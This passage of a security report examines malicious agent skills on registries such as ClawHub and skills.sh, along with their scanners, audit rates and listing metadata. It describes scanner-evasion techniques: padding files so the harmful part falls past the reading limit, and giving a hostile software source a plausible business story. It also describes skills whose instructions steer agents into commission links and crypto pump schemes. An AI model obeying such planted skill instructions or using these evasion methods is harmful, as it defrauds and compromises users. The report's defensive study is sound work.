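Trail of Bits attacked ClawHub by padding a file so that the harmful part came late. OpenClaw's scanner cut the file short and missed that part, and VirusTotal's model also failed to flag it. The most effective disguise in the laboratory experiment by Saha and colleagues exploited the same weakness. The attack supports their experiment because it shows that the live system, and not only their copy, read files incompletely.

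Trail of Bits aimed the other three skills at skills.sh and Cisco. One kept its instructions inside an office document, and another included a compiled file that did not match the readable source code. ClawHub's rule on file types would have kept out both, and Trail of Bits praises it for limiting attacks without meaningfully limiting what skills can do. The third skill changed a setting so that the user's computer would fetch software from a source the attacker controlled, and presented this as normal company practice. Cisco's scanner, running with Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported three low-severity concerns and rated the skill safe. It flagged the risk that someone might later hijack the source, but not the possibility that the source was hostile from the start.

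The four skills were written to get past scanners, so they can't be used to estimate how often scanners fail, but they show that a moderately skilled attacker can succeed quickly. Trail of Bits worked out the wording of the last skill in a few hours of trial and error, which was possible because the scanner stayed the same between attempts. An attacker can likewise keep revising a skill until it passes. ClawHub makes this easier by giving publishers their scan results, though honest publishers need those results to correct mistakes. Account holds make failed attempts on ClawHub riskier, but they don't affect tests on a scanner that attackers can run on their own computer.

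Trail of Bits describes ClawHub's scanning as a combination of VirusTotal and OpenClaw's own model, so its results don't show how the version with SkillSpector would have performed.

### Malicious skills that stayed on ClawHub

Unit 42 looked for real attacks on ClawHub between February and May 2026, after OpenClaw had started using VirusTotal, and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked.

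Two of them posed as trading assistants for Mac users and led to password-stealing software. One carried a "Pass" label and the other had no verdict. Both used a false installation requirement, as had more than 300 skills in an earlier campaign that researchers made public in February. ClawHub missed this well-known method because the attackers had changed the server and the malware.

The third skill also delivered password-stealing software, in a file its publisher had padded to an enormous size. The security company JFrog had disclosed it in March, yet in mid-May Unit 42 could still download it, and VirusTotal still rated it clean. Detection was not the only failure, because the skill was still available about two months after JFrog's public report.

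The other two skills contained no conventional malware. The first gave financial advice and told the agent always to use links that earned its publisher a commission. The second had agents pool cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a new token before they did and profit when outside buyers followed. A reviewer can recognise such schemes only by understanding who benefits from an instruction. OpenClaw's policy bans deceptive financial workflows, but a scanner designed mainly to detect password theft or destructive commands may not flag a commission link.

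Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined, so we can't tell from its five cases how common such failures are. But the cases came from real publishers rather than from a test, and OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts in all five cases when Unit 42 reported them.

### Fixes since the tests

The rule that keeps pending releases out of public view now covers both skills and plugins. This addresses a clear gap, since according to OpenClaw's documentation from May, a plugin could still be downloaded while its VirusTotal scan was pending. SkillSpector adds a scanner designed for instructions as well as code. In July, OpenClaw published *ClawScan*, an open-source program that can run several scanners and compare them on benchmarks. The documentation for *ClawScan* (2026) uses a skill from Trail of Bits as its example of a known malicious skill.

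Trail of Bits also submitted a change to Cisco's scanner. The change adds a strict mode that rejects files the scanner can't read, and extends the code analysis to two more programming languages. It doesn't help detect the skill with the plausible business explanation, because that skill follows the format.

None of these changes guarantees that a reviewing model reads a long file to the end. OpenClaw says ClawHub audits instructions and included files, but does not say how much of each file the model receives.

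### Full-file review and stricter handling of suspicious skills

Saha and colleagues recommend that registries review whole files, in sections if necessary. The main obstacle is cost, since OpenClaw already uses millions of tokens on its checks, and Trail of Bits cites the cost of running models as a reason scanners use weaker ones and cut files short. Reviewing in sections could also miss a harmful procedure that an attacker spreads across several sections, because each may look harmless, so the reviewer would need to consider them together at the end.

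A length limit could require fewer resources. Saha and colleagues estimated that 20 tokens made up roughly 1% of the average SKILL.md in their sample, which implies an average length of about 2,000 tokens. A registry could therefore refuse unusually long instruction files without turning away many honest publishers. The limit would have to cover every file an agent might read, because the padded file Unit 42 found was a README, not a SKILL.md. The registry could withhold a clean verdict on legitimate long files until a scanner or reviewer had read all of the text. ClawHub already labels audits it could not complete "Error".

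Blocking suspicious skills as well as malicious ones would address a different failure. In the experiment, that policy would have stopped every undisguised variant and about three-quarters of those with a checklist. But 87.1% of the skills with an instruction beyond the reading limit would still have passed, because the checks rated them clean. A registry needs both changes to stop the attacks that Saha and colleagues tested.

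Blocking every suspicious skill would hurt honest publishers. In OpenClaw's June data, more than a third of public skills had a suspicious verdict, and people would have to review a very large number of them before ClawHub could restore the legitimate ones. ClawHub could instead leave suspicious skills out of search by default, as Vercel does, and let users turn the filter off. This would protect agents that search unattended while barely inconveniencing a person who knows which skill they want.

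Trail of Bits expects better scanners to help only slightly and advises organisations with sensitive data to avoid open marketplaces. That pessimism is justified when a determined attacker can test each version in advance. But the publishers of the two trading assistants reused a method that researchers had described three months earlier, and a check for that method could have stopped both skills before anyone installed them.

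## What a scanner verdict tells a user

How much a user should trust a warning on a skill depends on what the label means and how often the scanner is wrong. Researchers and registries in early 2026 put the share of bad skills anywhere from 0.16% to 46.8%, with much of that spread arising because they counted different things. Even a fairly accurate scanner can be wrong about most of the skills it flags, because honest skills far outnumber malicious ones.

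### Malicious, vulnerable and suspicious

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying et al., 2026) classifies skills by the author's intent and the harm the skill can do. A skill is malicious if its author designed it to compromise the user, even if the attack would fail. It is suspicious if a reviewer can't tell what the author intended, for example because some instructions are scrambled without explanation. A skill written for a legitimate purpose is risky if it could still cause harm, and benign if it has no identified harmful behaviour. Other researchers often call risky skills vulnerable, because a weakness in them exposes the user to accidents or to attacks by third parties.

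Suppose calendar-helper needs the user's calendar password. An honest version takes it from the computer's password store, sends it only to the calendar service and says so in its description. A vulnerable version does the same job but has the agent type the password into commands, which may be logged. A malicious version also sends a copy to its publisher. A suspicious version sends the password to an address that its description doesn't explain, so a reviewer may not know whether the address belongs to a synchronisation service or a thief.

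All four versions handle a password, so a rule that searches for password access would flag them all. Yang and colleagues identified this as a common cause of false alarms when they read the findings of six scanners.

Registries use the labels more loosely. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Rivera and colleagues at OpenClaw and NVIDIA (2026), explains that "suspicious" on ClawHub means a user should review the skill before trusting it. One skill labelled suspicious is a remote control for Roku television devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It works as advertised but also accepts commands through Telegram, which its documentation barely discloses. ClawHub rates another skill clean because it is open about copying meeting notes with the user's own login token, even though NVIDIA's SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100.

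A "malicious" verdict on ClawHub can also cover skills that don't target the person who installs them. Koc and colleagues give the example of a browser skill that advertises ways around websites' bot detection.

### Five audits and what they counted

The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The listings posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and automatic updaters, and delivered malware disguised as a prerequisite. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, but the registry had grown to over 10,700, so their share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7%.

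*ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, labels only 49 "likely malicious". Its auditors judged skills against a standard list of security risks in language-model applications. One of the 49 collects full credit-card details and makes purchases by itself. Either a thief or a careless developer who wanted to automate shopping could have written such a skill.

For a technical report, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) ran the security company Snyk's scanner on 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February. The scanner flagged at least one critical issue in 534 of them (13.4%). The team confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand but did not have time to review every flagged skill. They also counted 1,467 skills with an issue of some other severity, a category that includes any skill with direct access to money. In its announcement, Snyk (2026) called these "1467 Malicious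 Payloads" and claimed to have found prompt injection in 36% of skills. The report's figure for prompt injection on ClawHub is 2.6%.

Two research teams led by Yi Liu studied skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index public repositories. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 31,132 skills that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. The paper's definition of "vulnerability" includes deliberate attacks, careless code and dangerous patterns, such as not specifying the exact version of a software library. Only 5.2% of skills had patterns that the researchers considered strong signs of malicious intent.

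The broad definition of "vulnerable" explains the high total much better than the scanner's mistakes do. In a hand-labelled test, 86.7% of the scanner's detections were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If both rates held for the whole collection, the false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out, and the true share would be about 27%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked for harmful behaviour instead. They used text patterns and a language model to select 4,287 candidates from 98,380 skills. They ran each one in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its network traffic and file access. The runs produced warning signs for 762 candidates, and two researchers confirmed 157 of those as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills.

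That figure is a lower bound. The researchers ran each skill for at most 60 seconds and did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. They reviewed a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more among all the candidates. Most of the others had triggers that had not fired during the test.

| Audit | Skills | What the auditors counted | Result |
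|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 for OpenClaw | "Likely malicious" skills | 49 (1.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 from ClawHub | Skills with a critical scanner finding | 534 (13.4%) |
| Liu and colleagues, vulnerability study | 31,132 from two indexes | Skills with any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, behavioural study | 98,380 from the same indexes | Malicious skills confirmed by running them | 157 (0.16%) |

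### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The mean of these five rates is 10.7%, but that number doesn't describe any group of skills because it mixes confirmed attacks with careless programming and unreviewed alerts. Pooling Koi's and Snyk's results would also count many skills twice, because both audited the same registry within days of each other.

Copies distort the rates further, because an attacker can publish the same skill under hundreds of names. A single actor accounted for 54.1% of the malicious skills in the behavioural study. *MalSkillBench* (2026) includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, but 193 were left when Yang and colleagues removed duplicates. The full count is useful for estimating how often a user might come across a bad listing, and the count without duplicates for estimating how many different attacks a scanner has to recognise.

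Even when two auditors count the same thing, their results may differ because of timing. Lakera, another security company, linked 44 of 4,310 OpenClaw skills (1%) to ClawHavoc, whereas Koi linked almost 12% of its sample. Lakera may have examined the registry after many of the skills were gone.

Reviewers can also disagree about a confirmed case. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills from the behavioural study and judged only 95 malicious. They reclassified 34 as benign and excluded the other 28 as risky or suspicious. The registries had removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them, and Liu's team took the removals as independent support for their labels. The re-examination weakens that support, since a registry may remove a reported skill as a precaution.

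These rates also don't measure the risk of a typical installation. Snyk told readers that a skill installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, but that would be true only if people chose skills from ClawHub at random. Snyk's own scanner found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh.

Researchers have confirmed well under 1% of skills as malicious in large collections from several registries. *MalSkills*, for example, reports 400 confirmed cases among 150,108 skills from seven registries, or 0.27%. The share was above 10% on one registry during an active campaign.

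### How far scanners agree

In March 2026, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues assembled 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub for *Context Matters* (2026). The registries' scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The registries used different scanners, so these rates do not establish that ClawHub is almost eight times as dangerous as SkillsDirectory. ClawHub combined VirusTotal with a language-model reviewer, while SkillsDirectory relied on more than 50 fixed rules.

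Holzbauer and colleagues also ran the same two tools on skills from ClawHub and skills.sh. Cisco's scanner flagged 16.74% of skills on ClawHub and 14.04% on skills.sh. A classifier they built with GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8% and 27.28%. ClawHub still had the higher rate, but the gap was much smaller than in the registries' own figures, so much of the original difference probably came from the scanners.

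They then compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh that all five had analysed. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these skills.

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

Almost 72% of the flagged skills had a warning from only one scanner. How much two scanners seem to agree also depends on how many skills each one flags. The skills flagged by both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 classifier made up 33% of Cisco's list but only 10.2% of the classifier's, because the classifier's list was about three times as long.

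Scanners can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they examine different things. Koc and colleagues studied 67,453 ClawHub skills, of which the registry rated 25,504 suspicious and only 206 malicious. VirusTotal, which is good at recognising known malware in files, flagged 150 of the 206. SkillSpector, which concentrates on a skill's instructions and the access it requests, flagged 14 of the malicious skills but 75.3% of the suspicious ones. If ClawHub ignored every warning that only one scanner raised, it could lose most of what each scanner contributes.

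The study can't show which scanner was right, because the registry's verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results. Xiong and Zhang addressed this by having two experienced reviewers judge 180 ClawHub skills without seeing any scanner's output. Of the skills the reviewers thought needed attention, ClawHub's language-model scanner had flagged about 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the fixed rules 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

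The reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, so those missed cases were not necessarily attacks. The skills also came from a pool of only 276 whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly to an archive, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

### What repository context changed

A skill that seems dangerous on its own may make sense as part of a larger project. For example, a script that opens network connections is less surprising in the repository of a network-testing tool. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how much this context matters. They took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own classifier had rated as high risk, and used a language model to compare each skill with its repository's documentation and code. Of 2,887 skill and repository pairs, only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

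This result shows that many warnings have an innocent explanation, but it doesn't show that 99.48% of the flagged skills are safe. In the other 15, the skill fits its repository, but the repository itself looks suspicious. Another 121 skill-repository pairs scored poorly on a measure that combines the skill's fit with the repository and how established the repository was. Some of these might also deserve a review, because an attacker could hide a skill in an unrelated project. Counting them all as suspicious would raise the suspicious share to at most 4.7%.

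The language model received at most three other files from each repository and at most 100 lines of each, so an attacker could again have hidden something in the rest. Two researchers checked a random sample by hand and judged all 18 repositories that were still available to be benign. Finding no malicious repositories among 18 is statistically compatible with a malicious share of up to about 15%.

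Holzbauer and colleagues had to leave out ClawHub because its skills lack a linked GitHub repository. Their test therefore does not show how many of the warnings behind ClawHub's 46.8% figure were false. The test is cheap where it applies, costing about $24 for the whole sample.

The same study found 121 skills on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that attackers could have taken over through seven abandoned repositories. If a GitHub user changes their account name, someone else may be able to register the old name and create a repository at the old address. A registry that still points to that address would then send users the new owner's files. The researchers confirmed that the names were available, registered the accounts to protect users, and told the registries. Most of these skills on skills.sh had few downloads, but one had 2,032. ClawHub is less exposed because it supplies the files itself.

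### What "flagged" and "clean" mean

Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills and 2% of them are malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 10% of the others. These numbers are invented to show how a scanner's error rates affect its verdicts.

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not malicious | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

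The scanner catches nine out of ten malicious skills, but only 180 of the 1,160 skills it flags (15.5%) are malicious. The other 980 are false alarms, because the scanner also flags 10% of benign skills, which far outnumber malicious ones.

A warning raises the chance that a skill is malicious from 2% to 15.5%, which is a good reason to read the skill before installing it. A clean verdict lowers the chance to about 0.23%. That risk may be acceptable for a skill that formats text, but less so for one that can move money. A clean verdict is weaker evidence of safety if the publisher tested the skill against the scanner in advance.

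The chance that a warning is correct also depends on how common malicious skills are. If 11.9% of the skills in a registry were malicious, the rate Koi found, about 55% of the same scanner's flags would be correct. At the behavioural study's rate of 0.16%, only 1.4% would be correct.

Tests of real scanners have produced very different error rates. Yang and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner with the language model Qwen3.6, and tested skill-vetter, a set of review instructions for a coding agent. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) report other tests of Cisco's scanner. The table applies these results to the same 200 malicious and 9,800 honest skills.

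| Scanner and test | Malicious skills caught | Honest skills flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, Yang and colleagues | 186 | 617 | 23.2% |
| Cisco with Qwen3.6, Yang and colleagues | 190 | 1,744 | 9.8% |
| Cisco, *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 183 | 5,390 | 3.3% |
| Cisco, local mode, *MaliciousSkillBench* | 13 | 39 | 24.9% |

Published detection rates for Cisco's scanner range from almost nothing to nearly everything, depending on its settings, the test skills and what the testers counted as a flag. In local mode, it rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses 187 of the 200 malicious test skills, so a clean verdict means little. The test collections are not random samples of a registry, so these figures illustrate the published error rates and are not forecasts for ClawHub.

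### Why false alarms make blocking costly

If the invented registry blocked everything its scanner flagged, it would remove 980 honest skills to stop 180 malicious ones. If people reviewed each flagged skill first, at ten minutes per skill, the work would take about 193 hours, including 163 spent on honest skills. At the same pace, the 25,504 suspicious skills in the data from Koc and colleagues would take one full-time reviewer about two years.

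Showing a warning takes less work, but people stop paying attention if most warnings are wrong. Yang and colleagues collected 84,560 SkillSpector reports from ClawHub and found that the scanner advised against installing 45.8% of the skills. Users who followed that advice would have to give up almost half the registry. If they routinely ignored it instead, they would also miss the correct warnings.

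A second scanner could reduce false alarms. Suppose the registry sent its 1,160 flagged skills to another scanner with the same error rates and independent mistakes. The second scanner would flag 162 malicious skills and 98 honest ones, so about 62% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the registry would now miss 38 malicious skills instead of 20. In practice, the mistakes wouldn't be fully independent, since an honest skill that reads a password could easily set off both scanners. Human review therefore works best on the flagged skills that could do the most damage or that many people are about to install.

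### What a usable verdict should state

A verdict should identify the exact version of the skill that the scanner examined. On ClawHub, a version number is enough because published versions cannot change. On an index such as skills.sh, the verdict should also include a fingerprint of the files, because the publisher or someone who has taken over an abandoned repository can replace them without changing the address.

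The date of a verdict matters because scanners and registries change. Holzbauer and colleagues found in March that VirusTotal had flagged 36.20% of the ClawHub skills for which it had a result. Koc and colleagues found 8.0% in data from 31 May. The registry had grown by then, and the two teams may have treated some results differently. Still, a user who saw only "flagged by VirusTotal" could not tell which period the warning came from.

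A verdict should give the scanner's version and settings, including any language model it uses, because the same scanner can perform very differently with a different model. Yang and colleagues ran Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard on the same test skills with two language models. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and ranges from 0 to 1 (best), was 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6.

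A reason lets the user check whether the warning makes sense. One security page on skills.sh gives a risk level of medium, the date of analysis and two coded findings with explanations. Both findings are about the skill downloading other skills from a public registry. Someone who wants a skill installer can see that these downloads are its purpose and decide whether to accept the risk. Reasons are useful on clean verdicts too, because Yang and colleagues found that scanners sometimes noticed malicious behaviour but rated it too mild to block or dismissed it in a later review.

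Finally, the verdict should state which files the scanner read, whether it read them to the end and whether it ran the skill. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries mark unreadable files as "unresolved" rather than clean. For calendar-helper, a useful verdict might report that a named scanner checked version 1.2 on 3 September and rated it suspicious because it sends the calendar password to an undisclosed address. It would add that the scanner read SKILL.md and the time-zone script in full but could not open the list of holidays, and that nobody ran the skill.

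## What a listing shows and who supplies it

A scanner verdict is one field in a listing, and people who never open the registry's website may not see it. Publishers write most of the other fields. ClawHub and skills.sh both have public APIs, and the data these return show how much of a listing reaches a command-line tool or an agent.

### The fields of a listing

A skill on ClawHub can have three names. The slug is the short name in its web address and install command, and ClawHub derives it from the folder name unless the publisher chooses another. The display name is the title in the catalogue. The third name is in SKILL.md, which the agent reads after installation. OpenClaw's *Skill format* explains that ClawHub keeps the slug and the display name separate, so a user could pick "Calendar Helper" from a list and install a skill that the agent knows by another name.

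ClawHub takes the search summary from the description in SKILL.md, so the same text appears in search results and, after installation, in the agent's system prompt.

Publishers also choose up to three categories from a fixed list of 14, and up to five topics in their own words. ClawHub refuses categories that are not on the list, but OpenClaw's publishing rules do not mention checking whether a category suits the skill. Plugins have one category each, which a language model assigns if the publisher does not. On ClawHub, "tag" usually refers to a label that points to a version, such as "latest", rather than to a category or topic.

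On ClawHub, version numbers start at 1.0.0, and each later release raises the last digit unless the publisher sets a number. A new version may reflect only a minor change, because changing a skill's topics with the publish command also creates one. On skills.sh, the detailed record has a fingerprint of the files instead of a version number.

| Field | Who supplies it | What the registry checks | What it is used for |
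|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Publisher | Format | Search, display, installation |
| Description | Publisher | ClawScan compares it with the contents | Search; the agent's decision to load the skill |
| Category and topics | Publisher | Fixed list of categories; some topics refused | Browsing |
| Publisher | Account holder, or the source repository or domain | On ClawHub, the right to publish under that name | Identifying the source |
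| Version or fingerprint | Publisher or registry | Format of the number; the registry computes the fingerprint | Updates; matching a verdict to files |
| Counts | Users, through downloads, installations and bookmarks | Removal of repeated events | Ranking |
| Declared requirements | Publisher | ClawHub's scanners compare them with the contents | Setup and review |
| Capability labels | Registry, using fixed rules | No separate check described | Warnings about risky actions |
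| Verdict | Registry and outside scanners | Moderators can overrule it | Warnings and blocking |
| Official badge | Registry | Staff decide who qualifies | Recognising selected publishers |

### What reaches the command line and the agent

A program that searches either registry receives only part of this information.

| Field | ClawHub search result | skills.sh search result |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Yes |
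| Description | Yes | No |
| Publisher | Yes | Yes, as a repository or domain |
| Version | Yes | No |
| Downloads or installations | No | Yes |
| Scanner verdict | No | No |

ClawHub added the publisher fairly recently. The search response that OpenClaw documented in May contained the slug, display name, summary and version, but not the owner. An agent that relied on that response could not tell whether a calendar skill came from a calendar company or a stranger.

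A program that doesn't filter out suspicious skills has to make another request to learn the verdict. Even a skill's detailed record contains moderation data only if ClawHub has flagged the skill or the skill's owner requests the record. A program that doesn't account for this can mistake a missing warning for a clean verdict. OpenClaw has a separate call that returns the verdicts for up to 100 exact skill versions at once, so an agent's host could check every candidate before installing one.

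ClawHub now lists some skills whose files stay on GitHub. When a program asks to download one, ClawHub returns the location and fingerprint of the files if the scan result is clean or suspicious, but it doesn't say which. A program that goes straight to the download therefore can't tell a suspicious skill from a clean one.

skills.sh's *API Reference* describes a similar separation. Search results contain installation counts but no audits, which a program must request skill by skill. Five companies now supply them, since Runlayer and ZeroLeaks have joined Gen, Socket and Snyk. Each audit gives a result of "pass", "warn" or "fail", a date and a one-line summary. If nobody has audited the skill yet, the program gets an error rather than a warning. Being listed is weak evidence by itself, because Vercel excludes a skill entirely only if it fails every partner's audit.

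People see more information on the web pages. skills.sh shows a skill's source repository, its audits and the agents people use it with most. ClawHub's page for a guide to writing skills that pass ClawHub's scanner showed two "benign" verdicts, with the reviewer's confidence and reasons.

People can also preview text files on ClawHub, but they have to download other files and open them elsewhere. This limitation matters more than it did when Trail of Bits praised ClawHub for restricting file types. According to OpenClaw's current description of the format, ClawHub accepts regular files with any extension and passes all of them to its security scanners.

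An agent that chooses a skill from search results alone sees, on ClawHub, mostly text written by the publisher and, on skills.sh, mostly a name and a popularity count.

### Claims, badges and evidence

ClawHub bans 16 words and phrases as topics, including "official", "audited" and "staff pick", regardless of capitalization. OpenClaw describes this as a rule for topics and mentions no equivalent for descriptions. A publisher could still describe calendar-helper as "the officially verified calendar assistant", and such wording can affect which skill an agent picks.

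A badge is better evidence because the registry decides who gets it, though its meaning varies by registry. On skills.sh, the official collection consists of skills from the organisations that make the technology, such as a database company's skill for its own database. On ClawHub, only OpenClaw's organisation and the personal accounts of its current members can publish plugins in the official channel. ClawHub also has an official badge for publishers, which is not an endorsement of each of their plugins. Creating an organisation account, which anyone can do, does not earn the badge.

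The badge in the Dart programming language's registry has a more specific meaning. According to Dart's *Verified publishers*, the registry checks that a publisher has administrative access to an internet domain, then shows the badge in search results and on package pages. The check proves that the publisher controls the domain but doesn't show whether the code is safe. The badge is still useful to someone who already trusts the company behind the domain.

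ClawHub's skill search returns the publisher's handle, display name and picture, but no field for a badge. The handle is the safest of the three to check, because ClawHub refuses a new organisation's handle if another account already uses it, while OpenClaw mentions no such rule for display names. A claim of verification in the description may be the only text about trust that an agent sees in these results.

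Links to source code also vary in quality. A publisher can enter any web address as a skill's homepage. ClawHub records a stronger link, called provenance, when it resolves the exact GitHub repository and commit (a saved state of the files) itself. Otherwise, the provenance field reads "unavailable". ClawHub's web importer also requires the repository to belong to the signed-in account.

OpenClaw's command for verifying a skill checks the skill's security review and does not establish who the publisher is. It succeeds only if the chosen version has a clean ClawScan result, no malware block and a generated summary called a Skill Card.

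### Names as identity

Under a flat naming system, everyone shares one set of names, and whoever publishes calendar-helper first gets it. A publisher-qualified system adds the owner's name, so @alice/calendar-helper and @bob/calendar-helper can coexist. ClawHub now identifies skills this way, although some of its calls still accept a slug without the owner's name. Adding the owner's name removes the ambiguity that Jia and colleagues found in skill names, if users and agents keep it when they copy a skill's name.

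If an owner deletes a skill, ClawHub reserves the slug for 30 days, after which another publisher can claim it. An old guide that tells people to install the skill by slug alone could then lead them to a different publisher's skill. Slugs that moderators remove for security reasons do not become available on this schedule.

skills.sh inherits its names from elsewhere. A skill's identifier combines its GitHub owner, repository and slug, or a domain and a slug if a website hosts it. skills.sh calls these identifiers stable, and they are stable as text. Control of the GitHub account or domain can still change, as it could have for the skills in abandoned repositories that Holzbauer and colleagues found.

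Typosquatting means registering a name that people could mistake for another, usually a misspelling such as "calender-helper". Adding the owner's name doesn't remove this risk, because an attacker can imitate that name too. ClawHub handles can contain hyphens, dots and underscores, so "acme-tools", "acme.tools" and "acme_tools" are all valid. Unless ClawHub compares similar handles or reserves them, three unrelated people could own them.

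A scope is the part of a package name that identifies the owner, such as @acme in @acme/calendar. SafeDep's *npm Scope Squatting* (2026) defines scope squatting as registering an unclaimed scope that appears to belong to a trusted company. In the ClawHub case, publishers used the exact scopes of OpenClaw and ClawHub, so a reader checking for misspellings would have found none.

### The ClawHub scope-squatting case

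In June 2026, the security company Manifold examined ClawHub's 1,508 plugins, 557 of which had a scope in their names. It found 23 under @openclaw or @clawhub, including @openclaw/security-gate, that belonged to unrelated accounts (Underhill, 2026, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*). All 23 could run code, so someone who trusted the name might have given a stranger's program access to their agent.

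Manifold reviewed the 23 plugins by hand and found no malicious code, so the case shows a failure to establish identity rather than a successful attack. Because the case concerns plugins, it doesn't measure impersonation among ClawHub's much larger collection of skills.

OpenClaw stated in documentation from May that ClawHub rejects a package if its scope does not match its owner. But the registry had not reserved the official scopes for their owners for every package already published, according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*. A check on new uploads can leave older packages in violation unless the operator also applies it to the existing catalogue.

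Manifold reported the plugins on 17 June. According to HEAL Security, by 19 June ClawHub had unlisted all 23 and added a formal process for disputing names. The response was quick, but it depended on an outside company noticing the problem.

OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* explains how disputes over names work. A claimant opens a public issue with evidence such as control of a domain, a GitHub organisation or the same scope on npm. Staff can transfer or reserve the name, hide the existing listing, ask for more proof or refuse the claim. They also consider how people already use the name, so owning a trademark does not guarantee success. This gives a real company a way to recover its name, but an impostor's listing may stay visible until someone complains.

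### Declared permissions and capability labels

In SKILL.md, a publisher can declare the programs, configuration files and environment variables that a skill needs. Environment variables are named settings that often hold passwords and keys. The declarations do not limit the skill to the listed items. If calendar-helper declares a calendar key, OpenClaw treats that key as required to run the skill, but the declaration does not prevent the skill from using other keys available to the agent.

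Declarations can also be incomplete. ClawHub's security analysis flags a skill if its code uses an environment variable that the publisher has not declared. NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for related problems, which ClawHub lists on an audit page as underdeclared capabilities, wildcard permissions and missing permission declarations. Such checks are easiest when code names the variable. If a skill instead tells the agent to use whatever calendar login it can find, a scanner has to work out what access the agent would need.

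In May, ClawHub also used fixed rules to generate capability labels such as "requires-wallet", "can-make-purchases" and "posts-externally", which most users can understand more easily than a list of variables. ClawHub applied a label when it detected the relevant behaviour, so a skill without "can-make-purchases" might still make purchases in a way the rules missed.

OpenClaw's current description of the scan response no longer mentions these labels. Its description of plugin search no longer includes the filter for plugins that execute code, which was in the May version. ClawHub ignores search parameters it does not recognise, so if OpenClaw has removed the filter, an older program that tries to exclude code-executing plugins would get them anyway, with no error message.

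Agents can also treat the same declaration differently. OpenClaw's requirements sit in a block named after OpenClaw, which other agents that open the same SKILL.md need not support. Some agents ignore the standard allowed-tools field, while others use it to approve the listed tools in advance. In those agents, a longer list means fewer permission prompts, although someone reading the listing might think the field restricts the skill to those tools.

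A registry could reduce the confusion by labelling each permission as declared by the publisher or detected by a scanner, and by naming the agents that enforce it. Unless the listing names those agents, a user cannot tell whether "calendar access only" is an enforced limit or just what the publisher intends.

### Listings copied by other directories

ClawHub publishes every skill under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it without naming the author. Directories that reuse ClawHub's listings have to link back, and OpenClaw asks them not to copy hidden or blocked skills or imply that ClawHub endorses them. ClawHub's search results don't include verdicts, so a directory that copies only those results won't get any.

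Copying can even make a skill look safer. ClawKit's *publisher-identity-verifier*, a listing in an outside directory, labels a skill for detecting impersonation "Official", "Verified" and "Safety 5/5". In ClawHub's *Publisher Identity Verifier* (2026), the registry's own reviewer rated the skill benign on 22 February, but with only medium confidence, and warned that nobody could verify its publisher.

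ClawKit's labels may come from the path in its install command. The path begins with "openclaw/skills", so software could have mislabeled a collection of community skills as OpenClaw's own work. Whatever the reason, the copy dropped a warning about identity and added a claim of verification.

Other directories show part of the verdict. The developer blog Rotifer describes a third-party ranking of ClawHub skills that labels each one "Suspicious" or "OK". These labels are more useful than no verdict, but they omit the reviewer's confidence and reasons, and "OK" could mean either that a review found no problems or that there was no result.

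Removals are harder to pass on to other directories. ClawHub can withdraw a skill from its own search immediately, but a directory with a saved copy has to refresh its data and detect that the skill is gone. ClawHub's bulk export provides public skills that changed within a chosen period, and OpenClaw's description of the export doesn't mention a list of removed skills. A directory that fetches only recent changes could keep a withdrawn listing indefinitely. Rotifer found that the skills ranked first and third by downloads were no longer available from ClawHub's download service.

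Copies can also change which publisher a user depends on. skills.sh lists a copy of OpenClaw's "clawhub" skill in a repository owned by another GitHub account, firecrawl. The directory mcpservers.org also lists the skill, and its command installs the firecrawl copy instead of OpenClaw's original. This may be harmless, but firecrawl can change its copy without OpenClaw's involvement, and an earlier verdict on the original would not cover the change. skills.sh can mark copies as duplicates in the data it returns, but leaves any filtering to other programs.

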